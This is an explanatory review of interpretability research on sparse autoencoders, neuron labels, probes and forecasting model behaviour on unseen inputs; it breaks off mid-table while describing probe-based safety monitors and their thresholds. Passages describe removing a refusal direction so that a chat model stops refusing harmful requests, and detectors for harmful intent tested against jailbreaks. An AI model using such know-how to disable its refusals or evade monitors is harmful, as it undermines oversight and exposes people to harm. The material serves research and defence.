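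A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. On Quora, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the others supplied 48 percent of all top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 percent of sentences, so these outliers don't explain it.

### Local, dataset-level and global directions

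The researchers distinguish three ways in which a concept such as mathematics could be arranged in the activation space. If the concept is global, moving in a certain direction from any starting point leads to more sentences about mathematics. If it is dataset-level, such a direction works only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics lie near one another, but no direction leads steadily toward them.

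They looked for directions of the first two kinds by counting words. For each neuron, they divided a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five values in random order would do this 1.7 percent of the time (2 of 120 orderings). In each collection, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-token pairs did, but only about 1.6 percent rose in all four collections or fell in all four.

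That last figure is low, but well above the 0.06 percent or so that the four separate rates would give if a token's behaviour in one collection were unrelated to its behaviour in the others. So BERT has some global directions, but most of the relationships found in a single collection do not extend to all four. The tokens that most often changed steadily in all four collections were very common ones such as "can", "is" and the quotation mark.

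Bolukbasi and colleagues think that neurons like 221 encode something much more complex than a single concept, and they advise researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets.

### How a sparse autoencoder depends on its training text

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because neurons are so hard to interpret. They look for better units than neurons, but they find them by learning from a particular body of text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common version called TopK. If x is the list of activations in one layer at one token, the autoencoder computes

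z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one entry's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active entries' directions, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average squared distance between x and x̂ over a large collection of text. In *Feature Drift*, each dictionary had 65,536 entries, of which 100 could be active at once, and the training text contained 2 billion tokens.

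The dictionary depends on the text because training minimises the average error over the text's tokens. An entry that reduces the error by g on a fraction p of tokens lowers the average by p·g. Suppose an entry for harmful requests would reduce the error by 50 whenever it applied, and an entry for a certain kind of line break would reduce it by 1. If harmful requests account for 1 in 100,000 tokens of web text and the line break for 1 in 50, the two entries would lower the average by 0.0005 and 0.02, so training favours the line break. In chat text where 1 token in 1,000 belongs to a harmful request, the harmful-request entry would lower the average by 0.05, so training favours that entry instead.

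This objective depends only on the training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the entries of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. For example, no entry should be active only when some other entry is also active. Real dictionaries met these conditions on their training dataset but violated them more and more as the test data became more distant from it.

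Two dictionaries can also differ for reasons other than the text they were trained on. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can yield different concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with relatively little training data, but that more data is needed to make its individual entries more reproducible. A fair comparison of two training texts would therefore repeat the training several times on each.

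### A dictionary without a clear entry for refusal

Refusal is a good test of this dependence because researchers already know a direction in the model's activations that controls it. A chat model is a base model, trained to predict text, that is then trained further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activations on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

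In earlier work that Galichin and colleagues cite, researchers trained two dictionaries on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens of general web text for one and 400 million tokens of chat conversations for the other. They tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few entries of each. One entry from the chat dictionary did better than 32 from the web dictionary. The most relevant chat entries were active at the end of harmful or harmless requests, while those from the web dictionary were active on things like line breaks in text about chemistry.

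Ordinary quality measures barely showed this. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81 percent of the variance in the activations and the web dictionary explained 75 percent. The 6-point difference is an average over all tokens, so it didn't show that the web dictionary had missed much of the one concept the researchers wanted.

The choice of text also mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on web text. The experiment used one small model and a single dictionary for each condition, so some of the difference could be chance, but a gap of 1 entry against 32 is unlikely to be chance alone.

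### Feature drift

Other evidence points to fairly good transfer. Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on general text using six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the matching chat models. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from general text to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the base model was replaced with the chat model. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9 percent better. The Qwen dictionaries transferred with almost no loss, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

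Earlier researchers had explained such transfer by saying that a chat model's activations are close to its base model's. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. They ran both models on identical text and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were between 13 and 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer. For these tokens they calculated two ratios:

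- The dictionary's squared error on the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, was between 0.3 and 0.7. The dictionary therefore captured part of what had changed in further training.
- The Jaccard index, here the overlap between the entries active for the two models, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Much of the description used different entries.

They call this feature drift. On their account, further training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. Similar activations are still enough to explain the other 83 to 87 percent of tokens. The low overlap is also a little hard to interpret, because entries near the cutoff of 100 can drop in or out after a small change.

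An experiment on refusal gives stronger support. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ranked the entries of a base dictionary by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 entries appeared in both rankings. A combination of the chat model's top 64 entries had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as removing the refusal direction itself. Using the base model's top 64 entries instead lowered it only to about 70 percent.

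This conflicts with the Qwen result less than it first appears to. The base dictionary could approximate refusal, but only by combining dozens of entries. Even 64 entries gave only a rough match, and with eight the similarity was 0.30. In both studies, a few entries were not enough to identify the concept.

Drift can also make labels inaccurate when a researcher reuses a dictionary. Suppose a researcher labels an entry from the web passages that activate it in the base model, and the entry later becomes active on harmful requests in the chat model. The dictionary still reconstructs the activations, but the label no longer accurately describes when the entry is active. Good reconstruction is evidence that the directions transfer, but researchers need to test the labels separately.

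### Searching for one concept in five kinds of question

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested entries directly on a concept that takes different forms in different texts, namely whether a question can be answered. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2, with about 131,000 entries each, and five datasets. Two contain questions about a short passage, and a third contains yes-or-no questions about one. The fourth gives values for two variables and an equation that may include a third, unknown variable. The fifth contains questions about the age of either a well-known actor or a person with a random made-up name.

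The researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, one of the passage datasets, to find the entries that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They also trained linear probes on the model's activations for the same examples. The best entries classified about 80 percent of new SQuAD questions correctly, and the probes about 90 percent.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that how well entries transferred ranged from nearly random to better than the probes across the tests. The best entries matched the probe on the other passage dataset but did badly on the yes-or-no questions. Some entries did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The entries and the probe both did well on the equations in layer 31, but considerably worse in layer 20. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference, so the poor transfer came from larger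 changes than rewording.

The dictionary did contain suitable entries, despite the failures. When the researchers searched it using each dataset separately, they found an entry that was more than 80 percent accurate on that dataset. In the SQuAD search, they had picked other entries that looked as good or better on SQuAD. Combining up to five entries improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single entry on the other datasets. An auditor with examples from only one domain could not tell which of several good entries would also work in other domains.

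### Dictionary entries against linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes more broadly, on 113 classification tasks in Gemma-2-9B. Its dictionary probe picks the entries whose average activation differs most between the two classes, then fits a weighted sum of them. The main alternative is logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe on all the activations.

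The dictionary probes gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, although the researchers had expected entries that stand for concepts to help in these conditions. To test the last condition, they used eight tasks whose test examples had been translated, reworded or otherwise altered, for instance by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally transferred better to these examples than the dictionary probes did.

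A label that fits a dictionary entry in one language can fail in another. In a task to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, one entry had the automatic description "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the entry was most active for English and inactive for French.

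The description was wrong, but English examples could not have exposed the mistake. "Mentions of living rooms" and "the English words 'living room'" fit them equally well, and a person or a language model naturally writes down the more meaningful of the two. The indirect-object template had a similar flaw, although in that case an experimenter had fixed the property that mattered, while here nobody had deliberately restricted the examples to English.

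Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the dictionary probes were relying on irrelevant entries. They had a language model rank eight entries by relevance, based on their descriptions, and then removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, far less than the probes had lost. They concluded that the relevant entries themselves failed to transfer.

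Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained on harmful and harmless requests, some wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). To test under distribution shift, they used requests from other datasets and jailbreaks absent from the training set. They also included harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

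A linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted test. The best single dictionary entry did much worse, even on the training prompts. A probe on about 20 entries was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on shifted prompts, or 0.039 after further training on chat data. So the dictionary had discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but was useful on new ones, and no choice of dictionary entries could have recovered it.

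These comparisons are a little unfair to the dictionaries, because a linear probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the property that the test measures, while a dictionary learns without labels. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar gap for images. On a small photograph collection, a supervised linear classifier scored 0.998 out of 1, while the best combination of dictionary entries scored 0.897. Smith's group also used the dictionary to clean its training data. An entry for question marks had revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and without this correction the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks.

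A dictionary may describe the model well even if it loses to a probe under distribution shift. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an ideal dictionary should outperform the probe, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. They still count the result against dictionaries, since a useful tool ought to help with a concept that people care about. It was one of several negative results that led the team to deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders.

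Linear probes do not always transfer. Smith's probe was almost perfect on new jailbreaks, but some of Heindrich's probes failed on new kinds of question, and their accuracy varied with the random sample of SQuAD used for training. The training data may explain part of the difference. Smith's training data included four jailbreaks and two harmless disguises, so the property appeared in several forms, while Heindrich's came from one dataset with one format.

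### A geometric account of the mismatch

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a general reason why a dictionary becomes less faithful on new text. A layer's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the dictionary mostly learns the directions that varied most in its training text. These directions rotate when the text changes, but the dictionary remains fixed.

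To measure this, they start with M, the average of h·hᵀ over a body of text, where h is the list of activations. The r eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the r perpendicular directions with the most activation energy, and together they span what the researchers call the active subspace. Let P_old and P_new be the matrices that project onto the active subspaces for the training text and the new text. P_dict is the corresponding matrix for the r strongest directions in the dictionary's decoder. The faithfulness gap is

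Δ = ‖P_new − P_dict‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A gap of zero means that the dictionary's main directions and those of the new text span the same subspace.

If the dictionary matches its training text, so that P_dict = P_old, the gap can't exceed a multiple of the change in M:

Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) · ‖M_new − M_old‖.

Here γ_old is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. When γ_old is small, the active subspace is poorly separated from the remaining directions, and a slight shift can rotate it by a large angle.

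The gap also limits how much of the new activations the dictionary's subspace misses. If L(P) is the average squared distance between h and its projection P·h on the new text, then

(γ_new/2)·Δ² ≤ L(P_dict) − L(P_new) ≤ ((λ_1 − λ_d)/2)·Δ²,

where λ_1 and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. The middle term is the loss that a better subspace of the same size would avoid.

Suppose the data is two-dimensional, r is 1, the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 for both texts, and the shift rotates the main direction by 30 degrees. Then Δ = √2 · sin 30° ≈ 0.71. Both sides of the second formula equal 4.5 · 0.5 = 2.25, so the loss rises from its minimum of 1 to 3.25. The first formula gives an upper bound of 1.41 on Δ, twice the true value.

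### Rotating the dictionary

If rotation is the problem, an obvious remedy is to rotate the dictionary as well. The method that Lim and colleagues propose leaves the encoder alone and changes only the decoder:

1. Collect about 2,048 unlabelled activations from the new text and estimate its active subspace.
2. Rotate the dictionary's main directions into that subspace, choosing the rotation that keeps the entries as close as possible to where they were.
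3. Refit the decoder so that the existing entry activations reconstruct the new activations well, with penalties for leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

Both changes have exact formulas, so neither requires training. The whole procedure took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B.

The researchers tested it on web text from after the models' training, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to make a model state falsehoods. To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 entries that appeared most important for the model's output and recorded how far the output's score fell, on a normalized scale. A larger drop means that the explanation had picked out entries that mattered more. These are the results for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct an MLP layer's output from its input:

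| Model and new text | Original dictionary | Retrained on new text | Rotated and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recent web text | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| GPT-2 small, financial filings | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2 small, misleading prompts | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1.4B, recent web text | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B, misleading prompts | 1.02 | 1.39 | 1.69 |

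Some competing methods came closer than retraining did. One added a second dictionary, trained on what the original failed to reconstruct, and scored 1.48 on recent web text in GPT-2. Gains for sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 were smaller, for example from 0.80 to 0.87 on recent web text. With a public dictionary for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the score on misleading prompts rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

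The researchers also tried rotation and refitting separately on misleading prompts in GPT-2. Rotation alone necessarily reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but faithfulness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised faithfulness to 0.85. Doing both gave a gap of 1.59 and the highest faithfulness, 0.96. The gap predicts how much of the activations a subspace misses, which is what the theorem covers, but a smaller gap doesn't by itself make the explanation more faithful. The rotation seems to help mainly by giving the refit a better starting point.

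Since the encoder doesn't change, every entry is active on the same inputs as before. The entry for "living room" would still be inactive on French text, where the correction could only change what the other entries contribute. Lim and colleagues also point out that an entry's meaning may change when its decoder direction moves, so a researcher would have to recheck old labels.

The correction also needs activations from the new distribution, including some held out for choosing a setting. A company that starts using a model on financial filings can easily collect these, but an auditor looking for behaviour that appears only after an unknown trigger has none to rotate the dictionary toward.

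## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from familiar ones

An auditor who has no examples of the inputs that matter has to rely on familiar ones. Several groups have tested how well this works by explaining models using only familiar data, then comparing the explanations with the models' behaviour on new data.

### Simplified models that stop matching the original

An attention head sets its weights by comparing lists of numbers. The current position supplies a query, each position it can attend to supplies a key, and a better match gets more weight. These lists are too long to read, so researchers often simplify them and interpret the simplified version. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, put the simplified versions back into the models and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. They tried three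 simplifications:

- Keep only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most.
- Sort the queries and keys into a small number of clusters, and replace each one with the centre of its cluster.
- Give all the attention to the best-matching token ("one-hot" attention).

The first two depend on data, and the researchers computed them from 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no data.

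The main task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The two-layer model appeared to calculate the depth in its first layer. In the second, it attended to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([{}", for example, the depth is 2, so the model should attend to "[" and predict "]".

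Keeping four of the 32 directions preserved nearly all of the model's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost always right. The original got about 75 percent of predictions right on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original was usually right.

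The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost some of the finer detail. A head that distinguished only odd depths from even ones would still predict the correct closing bracket after "([{}". After "([{<>}", where the depth is also 2, it would attend to "<", at depth 4, and wrongly predict ">".

Some of the gap arose because the familiar test was easy. None of its strings was longer than 30 tokens. When Friedman's group drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as on long strings with new patterns. So the simplification also failed on ordinary new data, and the near-perfect agreement came from an unrepresentative test. The deeper strings are better evidence of a failure to transfer.

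One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It matched the original model closely except on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the model generalized.

The researchers also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. For these words, when one head that behaved like an induction head was reduced from 64 directions to 16, agreement was 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on an unseen language. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, or in a separate test where models had to use a familiar verb in new combinations.

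### Two rules that agree on every training example

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could use patterns inside a model on familiar data to predict which rule it will follow on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

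| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | True | True | Familiar data |
| ((() | False | False | Familiar data |
|)( | True | False | Unseen test only |
| ))(( | True | False | Unseen test only |

Every training string satisfies both rules (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and proper nesting) or neither, so a model can label all of them correctly with either rule. The 1,000 unseen test strings all have equal numbers but improper nesting, so a model that compares the numbers labels them true and a model that checks nesting labels them false.

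The models had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also differed in the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On the unseen strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, and 61 of those had one layer. Three models answered "false" every time, and 28 did so for at least 90 percent of the strings.

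Li and colleagues describe the models as clustering around systematic rules. The clusters are visible, but by their own measure only 53 percent of the models settled into following one of the two rules on at least 80 percent of the unseen strings. Many of the others only tend to follow the nesting rule.

### What attention on familiar strings predicted

The researchers looked at how each head distributes its attention at the end of a string. They call a position a violation if the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In "())(" only the third position is a violation. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both.

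Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other positions. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, do so only when the last position is itself a violation, as in "()))". When it is not, as in "())(((", they attend more to the other positions.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar data went on to label most unseen strings by the nesting rule. The heads were present in 68 percent of the models that did so. The group then tested three ways of predicting the rule for models held out from the analysis, scored by AUROC:

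| Information about the model | Held out at random | Held out with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The middle column overstates how well the heads predict a model's rule, because one-layer models never have these heads and never learn the nesting rule. Training settings also predict the rule better in that column than in the right-hand one. The right-hand column is the more useful test, and there the training settings do little better than chance, while attention still predicts moderately well.

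The general statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of a string, don't refer to nesting, yet they predicted as well as the pattern the researchers had interpreted. Attention on familiar strings therefore carries information about the rule, but the interpretation didn't make the forecast more accurate. It did give the researchers a reason to expect the link, whereas predicting from the statistics requires a set of models whose behaviour on unseen strings is already known.

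### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make models follow it less often. Li's group disabled the heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes its attention pattern. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Disabling one head at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern. So although sign-matching heads correlate with following the nesting rule across models, they suppress it within an individual model.

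For this comparison, the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the unseen strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the unseen ones. When the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. Correlation and ablation do conflict, but the conflict mostly doesn't apply to the classification that produced the forecast.

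Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it often changed the answers to unseen strings substantially. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. The low correlation is partly to be expected, since accuracy on familiar strings changed too little to leave much variation to compare. Even so, an auditor who ablated these heads on familiar strings and saw no damage could easily have dismissed them as unimportant.

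### A heuristic visible only on unseen strings

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay instead answered "true" on the unseen strings that began with "(" and "false" on those that began with ")". This heuristic would be right only about 75 percent of the time on familiar data, because half of the false strings there also begin with "(". The models were right at least 99 percent of the time on that data, so they must have used more than the first symbol.

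Li and colleagues propose that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress only on familiar data. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had passed through a stage with the same accuracy of about 55 percent on unseen strings. None of the one-layer models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights, ended up with the heuristic.

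The models' answers don't require suppression, though. The rule "true if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis" labels every familiar string correctly, because a properly nested string always begins with "(". On the unseen strings the counts are always equal, so the rule's answer depends only on the first symbol. A model could apply this rule everywhere, and familiar data would never reveal the first-symbol condition, just as natural data never revealed the toy unit's weight on x2. The leftover circuit may supply that condition, but nobody has traced it in the weights.

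### The same test with English questions

The group repeated the forecast with 79 larger models, which had about 19 million parameters each and differed only in their random seeds. These models turn statements into questions. The right output for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" is "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can produce this output by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

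The two rules produce different questions from the unseen sentences. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Having such a head predicted the main-clause rule with 76 percent precision and 85 percent recall. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with such a head favouring the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on unseen sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so it did not show that the heads either promoted or opposed the rule.

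The evidence doesn't fully support the name "Main Auxiliary-Detecting head". In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would also fit the evidence. The correlation with the main-clause rule is informative, but familiar sentences can't establish which of the two the head tracks. The dictionary entry for "living rooms" that turned out to respond only to English had the same ambiguity.

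### Forecasts that started from a causal account

Other groups first used interventions to work out how a model does a task, then used the result to predict its behaviour under new conditions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change that left the task itself the same. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows on the indirect-object task:

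1. On familiar prompts that the model gets right, use distributed alignment search to find the directions that record whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save its activations along those directions.
3. Insert them into several familiar prompts that contain other names.
4. Count how often the model then gives the name in the matching position. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

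When the researchers changed the language of the names, this method scored an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. In another task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell within a range. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 at predicting correctness when prices were in dollars. After the currency format changed, the probe scored only 0.627, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856.

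An ordinary probe trained on the causally relevant directions reached 0.693 after the currency change, so most of the improvement came from inserting the activations and observing the result rather than from choosing those directions. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases. One exception was a lengthened version of an instruction-following task, where the model's confidence in its answer tokens scored 0.931.

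Unlike Li's forecast, this method requires running the model on the new input. It could flag a probable mistake when an unusual prompt arrives, but it doesn't identify in advance which prompts will cause mistakes.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) predicted a specific failure in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model counts the characters since the last line break, and some attention heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one.

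On a wider range of text, the researchers noticed that these heads sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This string is a marker in git diffs, which record changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers therefore expected "@@" to disturb the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into a passage without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings that make people misjudge the length of a line.

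To check whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers tried inserting 180 pairs. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the model's top prediction. The few that reduced it more were mostly related to code or delimiters, and the counting heads also attended to many of them. This is good evidence for the account, because the prediction that a specific unusual input would cause trouble could easily have been wrong. But the researchers found "@@" by watching the heads on code, so the prediction still depended on natural data that contained the clue.

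Synthetic text also helped the researchers reach the account. They had found dozens of dictionary entries that all seemed vaguely about line breaks, and they couldn't tell from the natural exemplars how the entries differed. The entries' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic datasets.

A more general approach is to check whether a network uses similar circuits on several kinds of familiar input. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did this for 48 image classifiers. They trained each one on three of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the fourth. For each classifier, they extracted a circuit for every class in each kind of picture it was trained on. A classifier's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different kinds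 of picture, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

The score's ranking of the classifiers had a correlation of 0.88 with their accuracy on the unseen kind of input. The correlation was 0.58 for a standard measure that compares activations instead of circuits, and 0.73 for accuracy on the familiar kinds. The comparison with familiar accuracy matters most to someone choosing a model. The method needs several kinds of familiar input, because with only one the correlation was between about 0.4 and 0.5.

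Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking converges on the true one as the number of familiar kinds grows. The proof assumes that a classifier with higher accuracy on new kinds also has a higher score. This assumption is the part that most needs evidence, and the group supports it with experiments but doesn't prove it.

### Interventions or predictions as the standard

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs should be a separate goal from predicting the effects of interventions, and that an explanation can predict behaviour on unseen inputs without describing the mechanism correctly. They point out that other sciences make good use of correlations, such as the link geneticists have found between red hair and a different response to painkillers, while precise edits to a single gene can set off unrelated changes in the cell. The researchers add that causal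 findings about networks often fail to transfer.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that prediction without a causal account is fragile. In their example, if certain activations in a layer accompany refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, the researcher can conclude that the change works on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that these activations are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks. It is harder still to say what the model would have done on a particular prompt under a change nobody made.

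Joshi and colleagues direct part of their argument at researchers who judge interpretability by its success on measurable tasks. They argue that success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They call this a pilot study, and the result depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes".

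Their objection applies to Li's forecast. The link between hierarchical heads and nesting holds in one population of models, and the correlation doesn't explain when it would break. It weakened for combinations of depth and weight decay outside the sample. But the ablations in the same models showed that interventions on familiar data are no more reliable. In a larger model, Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers passed the intervention test almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest using prediction to choose between explanations that interventions can't distinguish.

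Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for explanations that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that helps choose masculine Spanish words could represent either "doctor" or "male". Ablating the neuron on the training text would have the same effect in both cases, but a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them.

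For anyone who has to rely on an explanation after the inputs change, predicting new behaviour is a more direct test than ablation. An explanation that fails it is of little use to them, even if the ablation results were good. But the test is hard to run. Li's group could check their predictions because they had hundreds of comparable models and knew how each behaved on the unseen strings. An auditor usually has one model and no record of what it does in the conditions that matter. A causal account may then be the best available reason to extrapolate, provided it yields a specific prediction that someone can check, as the one about "@@" did.

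The problem was also easier because the largest parentheses model has only about 153,000 parameters and the researchers knew both candidate rules before they looked inside. They expect random variation between training runs and individual heads to matter less in larger models. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and they suspect simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger divergences.

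Huang's test used a much larger model, but its shifts were fairly mild. The biggest one, rephrasing the indirect-object prompts, lowered the model's accuracy from 98 to 71 percent. In every case the model was still doing the same task and sometimes getting it wrong. None of the tests involved a large model that does the task well on familiar inputs but carries out a different one on unfamiliar inputs.

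## Detectors trained on artificial text and used on real conversations

Google and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, already run probes on messages that users send to their language models. Such probes must work on unlabelled conversations, but developers often train them on artificial text written for the purpose. They are therefore useful only if what they learn from that text transfers to real conversations.

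### From a probe to a monitor

A linear probe fitted to activations from labelled conversations gives each token a score. To use the probe as a monitor, developers average the scores over a conversation and choose a threshold τ. An average above τ sets off an alarm, which may block the answer or start a slower check.

They usually choose τ based on the false alarm rate they can tolerate. If that rate is 1 percent, they score many harmless conversations and set τ at the value that only 1 percent of the scores exceed.

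AUROC depends only on how the scores rank cases, so it can stay high while the monitor fails. In the following invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful conversations are both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. The developers set τ at 2.33, using artificial text:

| Invented case | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful cases caught |
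|---|---|---|---|---|---|
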